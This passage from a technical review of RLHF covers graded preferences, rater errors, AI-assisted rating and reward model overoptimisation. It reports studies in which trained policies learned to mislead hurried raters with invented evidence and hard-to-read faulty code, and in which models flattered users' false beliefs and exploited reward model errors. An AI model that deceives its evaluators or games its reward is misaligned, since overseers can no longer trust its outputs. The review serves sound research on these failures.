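All these methods require the developer to choose a number for each answer, such as 3 for "much better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the numbers from the data instead. They place thresholds along the scale of reward gaps and calculate the chance of each answer from

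P(answer at or below a threshold t) = σ(t − d)

where d is now the score of B minus that of A, and answers run from "A is much better" up to "B is much better". Suppose the thresholds on B's side are 0.5, 2 and 4, with matching negative ones on A's side. If B's score is higher by 2, the model gives a 12% chance that the rater calls B much better, 38% better, 32% slightly better and 11% about equal. The remaining 8% or so goes to answers that favour A. Training adjusts the scores and the thresholds together until they fit the raters' answers.

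If the model already puts every training pair in the right range, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss, so training never converges. Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty on large thresholds to prevent this. The problem is related to the earlier ambiguity between rewards and the rationality coefficient.

They trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and tested them on two benchmarks, giving 12 average scores. Their best version, which uses the same thresholds on both sides, came first in 7 of the 12. Averaged over all 12, it beat the margin and the weight by about 2 percentage points and soft labels by about 4. But the ranking of methods varied a lot between models. With Zephyr trained on HelpSteer2, for example, soft labels scored 0.807 on RewardBench, compared with 0.768 for the thresholds.

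Since every method learned from the same human answers, neither time nor rater error can explain these differences. But the study mostly compares ways of using graded answers, and only one test includes a model trained on winners alone. In that test, with Llama on HelpSteer2, the thresholds reduced RewardBench errors from 433 to 282. This is good evidence that the grades contain useful information, although it covers only one model and one dataset.

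Afsharrad and colleagues also report that, among the errors, the average score gap in the wrong direction fell by 87%. That figure is harder to interpret because the scale of a reward model's scores is arbitrary and the penalty on thresholds encourages small scores. Dividing every score by eight would reduce the average gap by about as much without correcting any errors.

The model predicted the grades themselves only moderately well. On 448 held-out pairs, it predicted the exact answer 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. Adding thresholds to an already trained reward model gave predictions within one level 49% of the time at best.

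#### Errors in graded answers

Afsharrad and colleagues also replaced 25% of the grades with random ones, and performance matched that of the clean data. However, if the random grades are spread evenly over seven options, three of which favour the wrong side, only about 11% of all labels end up with the wrong winner.

Shifting answers by one level hardly mattered, even when it affected every label, because the thresholds could adjust. That adjustment corrects for raters who say "much better" when others would say "better", but it wouldn't correct for a shared bias, such as a preference for long answers.

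### Written reasons

HelpSteer2-Preference includes the reasons raters wrote for their preferences, which allows a direct test of whether explanations help. Wang and colleagues trained models to read two answers, write a reason like the raters' and then name the better answer. These models scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a model trained the same way to only name the better answer scored 90.0.

Both tests used the same raters, answers and base model, so poor ratings are unlikely to explain the lower score. But the task became harder, because the model had to imitate free-form explanations as well as make a choice. Using up to three explanations per pair was better than using one, which scored 86.1. Wang and colleagues warn that a larger dataset or more structured explanations could give a different result.

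People may also write reasons that didn't drive their choice, as the experiment with swapped choices showed. Reasoning may still help a reward model, since a generative one can reason without copying a rater's explanation.

### Fitting the model to raters, and raters to the model

Another approach is to keep the answer format but change the assumption about how people choose. Robot studies usually assume that raters, like the simulated teachers, tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* that people instead judge each clip by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour.

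Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every move until it reaches a goal. In clip A, it starts ten moves away and takes three moves straight towards the goal. In clip B, it starts five moves away and takes three in the wrong direction. Both clips total −3, so the usual model predicts that people will be evenly split between them, though most would presumably prefer A. The regret is 0 for A and 6 for B, because the robot in B now needs eight more moves and will take 11 in all instead of 5.

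Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted human preferences better than total reward did. The rewards learned with the regret model also led to policies that served people's interests better. Both models used the same human answers, so the difference comes from the assumed link between rewards and choices, not from rater time, effort or errors.

This finding matters most for clips that start in different situations or stop before the task is finished. Two complete answers to the same question have the same best possible outcome, so they differ in regret by as much as they differ in reward, and the two models predict the same preferences. A developer who trains a chatbot on whole answers would gain nothing from this change.

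In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to bring people's choices closer to the assumed preference model rather than change the model to fit people. They showed people the reward totals or regrets that the model uses, trained them to follow the model, or changed the wording of the question. All three interventions had significant effects.

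Showing people the numbers demonstrates that raters can follow the model, but it isn't a practical way to collect data, because calculating the numbers requires already knowing the reward, which a developer normally doesn't. Training raters and asking clearer questions don't require knowing the reward. But they can change raters' effort and error rate as well as how they choose, so better results after training wouldn't show which of these changes mattered. A developer would also need to check that raters still report what they value and haven't just learned to give answers that fit the model.

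## Human experiments on tasks that are hard to judge

No answer format can help a rater who doesn't know which answer is right. Calibration to the task depends on both whether raters can tell good outputs from bad ones and whether their stated confidence matches their accuracy. A rater who knows no Portuguese and reports 50% confidence in every choice between translations can't tell which is better, but her confidence matches her accuracy. A rater who is right 60% of the time and always reports 95% confidence has some skill, but a developer who takes her confidence at face value will give her mistakes far too much weight.

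### Confident answers seem more accurate

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave chatbots hidden instructions to sound assertive or cautious, or to use complex or simple language. The chatbots wrote 1,500 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Online raters marked the factual errors and were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

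| Hidden instruction | Outputs with factual errors, according to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Even if every error the raters marked was real, they caught only about a fifth of the faulty outputs written without an instruction. On the same assumption, they caught 9% of the faulty assertive outputs and 57% of the faulty cautious ones. Complexity made little difference to how many errors raters marked.

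The researchers' sample has at most about 60 outputs per style, so each of their rates has a standard error of roughly five percentage points. That is too uncertain to establish that assertive outputs contained more errors, but the 22-point gap between raters and researchers on those outputs is far too large to be chance. The researchers also wrote the hidden instructions, and they acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased.

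Raters probably didn't look up much. They earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs they checked, and their median pay of over £13 an hour implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair.

In an earlier part of the study, raters sometimes saw an answer to a different question. They correctly marked it as irrelevant but also marked more factual errors in it, although its facts were no worse. A bad overall impression seems to affect judgments about particular faults, even when raters are asked about each fault separately. When other raters scored overall quality, factual errors lowered the score much less than refusals to answer did. Assertiveness correlated with quality at 0.68, though Hosking and colleagues can't tell whether assertive answers seem better or better answers seem more assertive.

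### Answers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in human preference data. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and used these features to predict which answer the raters had chosen. The predictions were right for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

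Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of whether an answer was preferred. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points, but even a bias of that size can grow much larger in the trained policy.

The researchers also tested raters directly with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that people use only ten percent of their brains. In each test, a user states the misconception, one reply persuasively agrees, and the other corrects the user and explains why. Five raters judged each pair of replies without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder to recognise.

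The reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned from both human and AI judgments, behaved similarly. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time. When the correction was only a line such as "I don't think that's right", the sycophantic reply scored higher 95% of the time.

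The 95% figure partly reflects a reasonable dislike of unhelpful one-line replies. The other comparison was also biased towards the sycophantic replies, because the researchers used a reward model to pick the most convincing of 4,096 and describe no such selection for the corrections. The test is therefore a poor guide to how often raters favour flattery in ordinary data, though a better one to what happens once training has selected for replies that score well.

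Sycophancy may have causes other than raters' preferences. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 versions of models from five families at different stages of training. Giving up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every version after it. But post-training includes imitating written examples as well as learning from preferences, and Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, add that researchers have not studied which answers people perceive as sycophantic. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was sycophantic.

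### Training on the approval of hurried raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training for approval makes a policy better or only more convincing. In one task, the policy read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The experimenters knew the right answers to the questions and had a full set of tests for the programs.

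One question-answering policy learned from a reward model fitted to human judgments of similar arguments, and another learned from a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the programming policy earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward imitates raters in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

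New raters then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the questions, 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

| Result | Questions, reward model for this task | Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
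|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that were correct | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Outputs that raters approved | Up 6.0 points | Up 9.4 points | Up 14.3 points |
| Judgments that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |
| Raters who made more errors after training | 71% | 76% | 90% |

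To keep the comparison fair, the fourth row covers only questions and problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

Raters became less accurate after the policy was trained, even though they put in at least as much effort. They used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after its training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote more tests for them. Training had changed the policy in ways that defeated the raters' usual checks. It invented more believable evidence and stopped contradicting itself mid-argument. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that a rater wrote. In one example, the raters' tests caught errors in a program from before training that passed 58.3% of the full test set, but missed those in a program from after training that passed only 26.8%.

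Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness. These policies did improve, and they misled raters far less often when they were wrong, so the flawed reward seems to be responsible rather than reinforcement learning itself. The programming result is weaker evidence about learned reward models, because a fixed rule supplied the reward. However, the rule matched raters' judgments almost as well as raters matched each other's, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.63.

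#### Raters' confidence

The raters in this study also reported how confident they were that each output was correct, from 0% to 100%. After the model was trained, they were more often 100% confident that a wrong answer to a reading question was correct. For wrong programs, they more often chose 75%, perhaps because they knew that such problems are hard. The payment rules discouraged answers of 50%, so these figures can't be read as exact probabilities. Still, a developer who gave extra weight to confident judgments would have been giving extra weight to many of the worst mistakes.

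Looking things up can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people who did online research on long answers written by GPT-4 became more confident in those answers, even when they were wrong.

### Why raters make the same mistakes

People who can't check a claim rely on cues such as tone, fluency and whether the argument seems coherent. Most raters use similar shortcuts, so an answer that fools one is likely to fool others. Training makes this worse because a policy gets more reward for a trick that works on most raters than for one that works on a few.

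*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence of how much raters' errors overlap. In this Google DeepMind study, 475 online raters checked facts in 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Judged against high-quality labels, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. If their errors were independent and equally likely on every sentence, the majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority, from an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right only 80.6% of the time.

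Raters must therefore have tended to make errors on the same sentences. For example, an error rate of 12% on four fifths of the sentences and 80% on the rest would fit both figures.

The results of Wen and colleagues suggest that training can make wrong answers convincing enough that adding raters no longer helps. After a model was trained on the Chatbot Arena reward model, individual raters accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7% before training. When most raters would accept a wrong answer, adding raters to a majority vote makes the vote more likely to accept it.

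Raters can agree with each other and still miss errors. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, raters had an agreement score of 0.64 on factual errors, where 1 is perfect, but they missed most of the errors that the researchers found.

### What makes raters more accurate

#### Help from an AI system

Jain and colleagues built an AI system that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about a sentence and rates it. On its own, it was right 87.7% of the time, much more often than the raters. To measure its confidence, they ran it 50 times per sentence and calculated the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or less, the system was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the system's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

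The researchers then tried ten ways of helping raters with the sentences the system was unsure about. Raters who saw the system's verdict, explanation and confidence relied on it too much. Showing only search results and selected quotations helped when the system was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This raised the accuracy of the combined method to 91.3%. If the sentences were still split between raters and system in the same way, the assisted raters must have been right on about 85% of their 280 sentences.

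As raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them worse. A short trial of an AI assistant could therefore overstate how much it helps a permanent team of raters.

Recchia and colleagues found no overall advantage in showing people a model's arguments for both possible answers to a question. They gave 192 people questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the participants read the arguments first, then everyone chatted with the model freely. The arguments did improve accuracy on questions that the model had got wrong.

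Critiques have similar limits. Jain and colleagues cite work in which CriticGPT, a model trained to find faults in code, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. Across 106 experiments in a review cited by Recchia and colleagues, combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to beat both when the people working alone were better than the AI.

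AI help can also make raters' errors more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, a small study from 2026, four reviewers saw the same AI critique of a scientific paper and gave the paper scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four reviewers are too few to establish a pattern, but *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) also reports that AI suggestions anchored online workers' judgments on a subjective labelling task. That study leaves open whether experts would be less influenced. Either way, a developer who sees agreement rise after introducing an AI assistant can't conclude that accuracy rose too.

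#### Expertise, time and reference answers

Raters' knowledge of the subject matters most when an answer is objectively right or wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on reward models trained with both human and AI judgments, notes that its raters couldn't judge some mathematics and coding problems. Labels from people alone were worse than labels from people and language models together, particularly on objective tasks, where a language model with tools can verify the answer.

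Experts are an expensive alternative. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images and text, reports paying specialists $250 an hour and still having trouble finding suitable people. At that price, the typical $500,000 contract that Lambert describes would buy 2,000 hours, or 12,000 comparisons at ten minutes each.

The effect of time limits is harder to assess, because these studies don't compare the same raters with and without one. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that time pressure is not the only problem. The people whose judgments trained their task-specific reward model had no time limit, but the policy trained on that model still became more misleading. Raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points, about as much as when the reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. However, the raters who evaluated the final answers were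 short of time, and might have caught more errors with an hour for each answer.

A developer might instead collect fewer comparisons and spend the effort on better examples for the policy to imitate. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) simulated unreliable supervision with small language models and with people short of time. They concluded that repeatedly refining the examples matters more than preference optimization when supervision is weak.

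Reference answers should help if they are correct and raters trust them. Jain and colleagues came closest to testing this by giving raters search results, which let them compare a claim with an outside source. But in Hosking and colleagues' study, raters marked factual errors in 8.3% of the datasets' reference texts, more than in the outputs of any of the four chatbots. Either the references contained errors or the raters were wrong about them, and either problem would make references less useful.

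### Putting reliability into the Bradley-Terry formula

Developers can also keep the same raters and change how the reward model learns from their feedback. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 ICML workshop paper, proposes a Bradley-Terry model that accounts for how well each rater's feedback is expected to match their true values. In a test with raters who were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted reward models gave more weight to important qualities, such as factual accuracy, than reward models trained with existing methods did.

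Two common ways to make such an adjustment appear in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026). Let d be the reward gap in favour of B and σ(d) the usual Bradley-Terry probability. The first way gives each rater a probability q of reporting the choice that the formula predicts, and the second gives her a trust coefficient a:

P(rater picks B) = q × σ(d) + (1 − q) × σ(−d)

P(rater picks B) = σ(a × d)

The random-flip formula can give each rater a separate flip rate, 1 − q. The alternative is to give each rater a separate rationality coefficient, a. The two can predict similar choices on close pairs but different ones on clear pairs. At a gap of 2, a rater with q = 0.75 and a rater with a = 0.4 both pick B 69% of the time. At a gap of 5, the first rater picks B 75% of the time and the second 88%. The random-flip formula suits a rater who misclicks, while the rationality coefficient suits one who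 struggles mainly with close calls.

For hard tasks, estimates of reliability have to depend on the item as well as the rater. A nurse may judge medical answers well and legal ones badly. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) lets each rater's chance of reversing the correct preference vary with the pair. A reward model that gives less weight to the nurse's legal judgments can still learn to reward accuracy in legal answers from the medical judgments, as long as accuracy looks similar enough in both fields.

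The developer still needs to know how reliable each rater is. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* uses the comparisons to estimate raters' competence and the rewards together. *Users as Annotators* (2025) has users compare answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's answers more often, while careless users should pick each model's about equally often.

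Like the Dawid-Skene method, both approaches are better at finding careless raters than at finding false beliefs most raters share. Checked answers could reveal such beliefs, but developers have few checked answers for the tasks where they need them most.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what the rater believes the AI system did and interpreting her feedback in light of that belief. This extends Lang and colleagues' approach to raters who see only part of the behaviour, and it also depends on knowing what raters believe.

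### Whether judging stays easier than producing

Many researchers are more optimistic, because people can often judge answers they couldn't have written. If this remains true as tasks get harder, and the AI assistants that raters use improve along with the systems being judged, raters could remain useful even when the policy's answers draw on knowledge the raters lack.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people answered exam questions less accurately than an AI system, but they did better than the system when they critiqued its answers. On one set of mathematics questions, accuracy was 46.09% for the system's answers, 53.12% for people's critiques of those answers, and 56.25% for people's judgments of critiques. With a larger model, people also grew more confident at each step on the mathematics questions, and their time per task on a language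 exam fell from 22 to 15 minutes.

These gains are modest. The percentages are consistent with a total of 128 answers, and with so few, a difference of seven points could be due to chance. Even in the best result, over 40% of the judgments were wrong. Greater speed and confidence are useful only if accuracy keeps up, and the experiments on persuasive answers give reason to doubt that it does.

Jain and colleagues' combined method is better evidence. It paired raters with an AI system that was more accurate than they were, and its 91.3% accuracy was higher than either's. Raters could still contribute because their errors differed enough from the system's, and because the system's confidence could be used to decide when to ask them.

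In an earlier experiment with a more optimistic result, people who chatted with an unreliable AI system did better than either the people or the system alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that, on factual questions, people who continued the conversation beyond one turn were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the gain may therefore have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the system's answers to the rest. That works when people know things the system doesn't, but it doesn't help them catch the system's errors on subjects they know nothing about.

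These results are consistent with the claim that judging ordinary outputs is easier than producing them. Wen and colleagues' raters spotted about 70% of the faulty programs the model wrote before training, though they might have struggled to write many of those programs correctly themselves. They spotted 52% of the faulty programs it wrote after training. Raters' advantage depends on faults being visible, and training a policy to win their approval favours faults they can't see. An assistant that helps raters would have to improve at finding those faults as fast as training hides them, but trials of assistants so far have mostly used answers that weren't optimised to get past the assisted raters.

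## What reaches the trained policy, in tests and in products

An accuracy test checks a reward model on a fixed set of answers. During training, a policy keeps generating new answers and shifts towards the ones the reward model scores highest. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, training will produce more of it, even if the test contained hardly any. A flaw in the feedback can therefore damage the policy while leaving accuracy almost unchanged, or lower accuracy a lot and do little harm.

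### How training finds the errors

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers to a question and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Suppose the gold rewards of a policy's answers are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and compare two flawed reward models.

One reward model makes frequent random errors. It adds random noise to each answer's gold reward, with the same variance as the gold reward, so it ranks only 75% of pairs correctly. The other makes a rare, systematic error. It scores every answer perfectly except the 1 in 1,000 that contains an invented citation, which it scores above all others despite a gold reward of −3. It still ranks 99.8% of pairs correctly.

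| Answers to choose from | Average gold reward, common random errors | Average gold reward, rare patterned error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | −3.0 |

With 1,000 answers to choose from, at least one contains an invented citation 63% of the time, and an answer with an invented citation is then always chosen. This is overoptimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while the gold reward falls. When the errors are random, half of the winning answer's score comes from error, but its gold reward still rises as the number of answers grows. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that independent noise of this kind can't make the gold reward fall if the gold reward is normally distributed and the noise is either normally distributed or confined to a narrow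 range.

Random errors in the labels differ somewhat from random errors in the scores, because a reward model fitted to a limited number of labels, some of them randomly flipped, learns some accidental patterns. A policy can exploit these patterns like any other error until training on more labels removes them.

Reinforcement learning is also less thorough than best-of-10,000 at finding rare answers. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed set of answers. When the answers have nothing in common, each one gets a push of

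probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

Training does little to reinforce an answer that the policy writes one time in a million, however much the reward model overrates it. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently improbable answers barely change the trained policy, although the answers must be more improbable if training runs longer.

This protection is weaker for real answers because they share features such as length and confidence. A policy's answers already vary in both, so training can make all of them slightly longer or more assertive without the policy first having to produce an extreme example. The most dangerous errors are therefore systematic ones that the policy can reach in small steps.

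An error in the reward model can even help training. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer worth 0.6 in 60% of cases, an excellent one worth 1 in 1%, and worthless ones otherwise. Its average reward is 0.37. Training pushes the policy toward each answer in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That push is 0.138 for the mediocre answer and 0.006 for the excellent one, so the policy mostly learns to write mediocre answers. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at 0, only the excellent answer gets a positive push. This kind of error can therefore prevent a policy from getting stuck near mediocre answers, which Shang and colleagues prove can last for an arbitrarily long time.

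### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overoptimisation with a simulated teacher. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the gold reward and labeled 100,000 comparisons without any errors. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and used them to steer a policy. They measured how far the policy had moved from the original by KL divergence, which for best-of-n sampling is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold reward followed

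best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends back down. In the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance its gain has fallen to zero. Halving β doubles both the height of the peak and its distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data with n up to 1,000, then checked its predictions for n up to 60,000.

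Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Penalising drift from the original policy acted like stopping training early and didn't raise the gold reward at a given distance from that policy, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

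The labels in this experiment came from a teacher that never erred, so overoptimisation doesn't require bad raters. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They also note that their setting leaves out a second problem, the gap between what raters' labels favour and what people want, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

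Policies trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits these policies too, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold reward. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the effect and may have made it worse.

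#### How much more data helps

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* relates the highest gold reward a policy reaches to the number of comparisons, M. In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, that reward grew roughly as √(ln M), so each tenfold increase in data added slightly less than the one before. The theory behind this relationship implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow only with the logarithm of M.

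The rule suggests that random label flips do little harm when data are plentiful. By the earlier 1/(1 − 2e)² formula, flipping 25% of 300,000 labels is equivalent to having only 75,000 clean ones. On the √(ln M) curve, that reduction loses about a fifth of the improvement gained by going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. This estimate combines two approximations, and the experiments used best-of-n sampling and reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy.

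### Adding 25% label noise

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton with smaller open models and flipped 25% of the labels. They trained five reward models on the same data, with different random starting points and data orders, and combined their scores in three ways:

- the average of the five scores
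- the lowest of the five
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement, measured by the variance of the scores

Suppose the five models score one answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score another answer 1.8. The first answer has the higher average, 2.0, because a single model greatly overrates it. Taking the lowest score favours the second answer by 1.8 to 1. Subtracting half the variance from the average also favours the second answer, by 1.8 to 0.

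In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the combined scores raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over a single reward model with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, policies that used the plain average still overoptimised, but those that used the two cautious methods did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small drift penalty, while a single reward model needed one 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

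The five models' scores differed much more from the start when the labels were noisy. This fits the idea that each reward model learns somewhat different accidental patterns from random label errors. The cautious methods work because a policy has to find outputs that all five models overrate. These methods should offer much less protection against a bias shared by the raters, since all five models would learn it from the same labels. Coste and colleagues didn't add such a bias to the labels.

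### When a less accurate reward model trains a better policy

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models for different numbers of steps to get a range of accuracies, then used them to train small T5 language models to answer factual questions. The best policies for relevance, factuality and completeness all came from moderately accurate reward models.

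This is weak evidence that accuracy does harm. Other reward models judged the policies, and they were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the most accurate models under test. A policy could therefore score well by matching a judge's mistakes. The researchers also picked the best results from a large grid of training runs, where chance can make almost any run come out best. The study covers one dataset and doesn't establish why a less accurate reward model would do better.

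*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers that the current policy tends to write. If these answers all get nearly the same score, the policy has little to learn from, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

Suppose a policy writes answers A, B and C a third of the time each, and both reward models below score answers from 0 to 1. The precise model uses most of that range for answers this policy never writes.

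| Answer | Gold reward | Precise model | Rough model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

The precise model ranks all three pairs correctly, while the rough one wrongly puts A above B. Both models' scores average 0.50. The formula for the push on an answer gives C ⅓ × 0.01 = 0.003 with the precise model and ⅓ × 0.30 = 0.1 with the rough one. When the pushes on A and B are included, the policy's gold reward at first rises 15 times as fast with the rough model. A developer could multiply the precise model's scores by 30, but this would make the pushes too strong on any questions where its scores were already well spread.

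Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time a policy needs to achieve a given gain. The bound is proportional to 1/∛(reward variance), so it rises tenfold if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000.

They tested this on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the gold reward. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, and made another by narrowing the spread of the gold scores without changing their order. They put all scores on a common scale before comparing them.

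| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the questions, training on one learned reward model even beat training on the gold reward. After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The negative correlation is partly due to including the squeezed gold reward, which is perfectly accurate, and there were only a handful of models. An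 average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Accuracy became more important as training went on. When policies were trained on learned reward models, their gold reward levelled off sooner than when they were trained on the gold reward itself, and could then fall. In best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

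Random label flips shrink gaps unevenly, which could therefore affect a policy even where accuracy holds up. That would fit the planted-error results. Razin and colleagues didn't plant flips, so their experiment doesn't show how much this matters.

### Whether benchmark scores predict the policy

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after policy training.

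*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 questions in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the questions are unpublished ones from real chatbot users, so a model is less likely to have trained on them. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark.

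One of the areas tests the gaps between scores as well as their order. For example, a chatbot asked to name a colour of the rainbow can correctly answer "red" or "green". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the correct answers. A policy trained on such scores gains more reward from replacing a wrong answer with a correct one than from favouring one correct answer, such as "red", over the others.

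Scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with the results of best-of-n sampling, but Malik and colleagues describe them as only a helpful signal for reinforcement learning. Policies could do much worse when the reward model came from a different line of language models than the policy, even if its score was high. Razin and colleagues likewise trained several policies with four public reward models and found that the best reward model differed between policies.

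Newer studies also find that reward models with similar benchmark scores can produce very different policies. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two generative reward models that scored similarly on three benchmarks. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the other collapsed.

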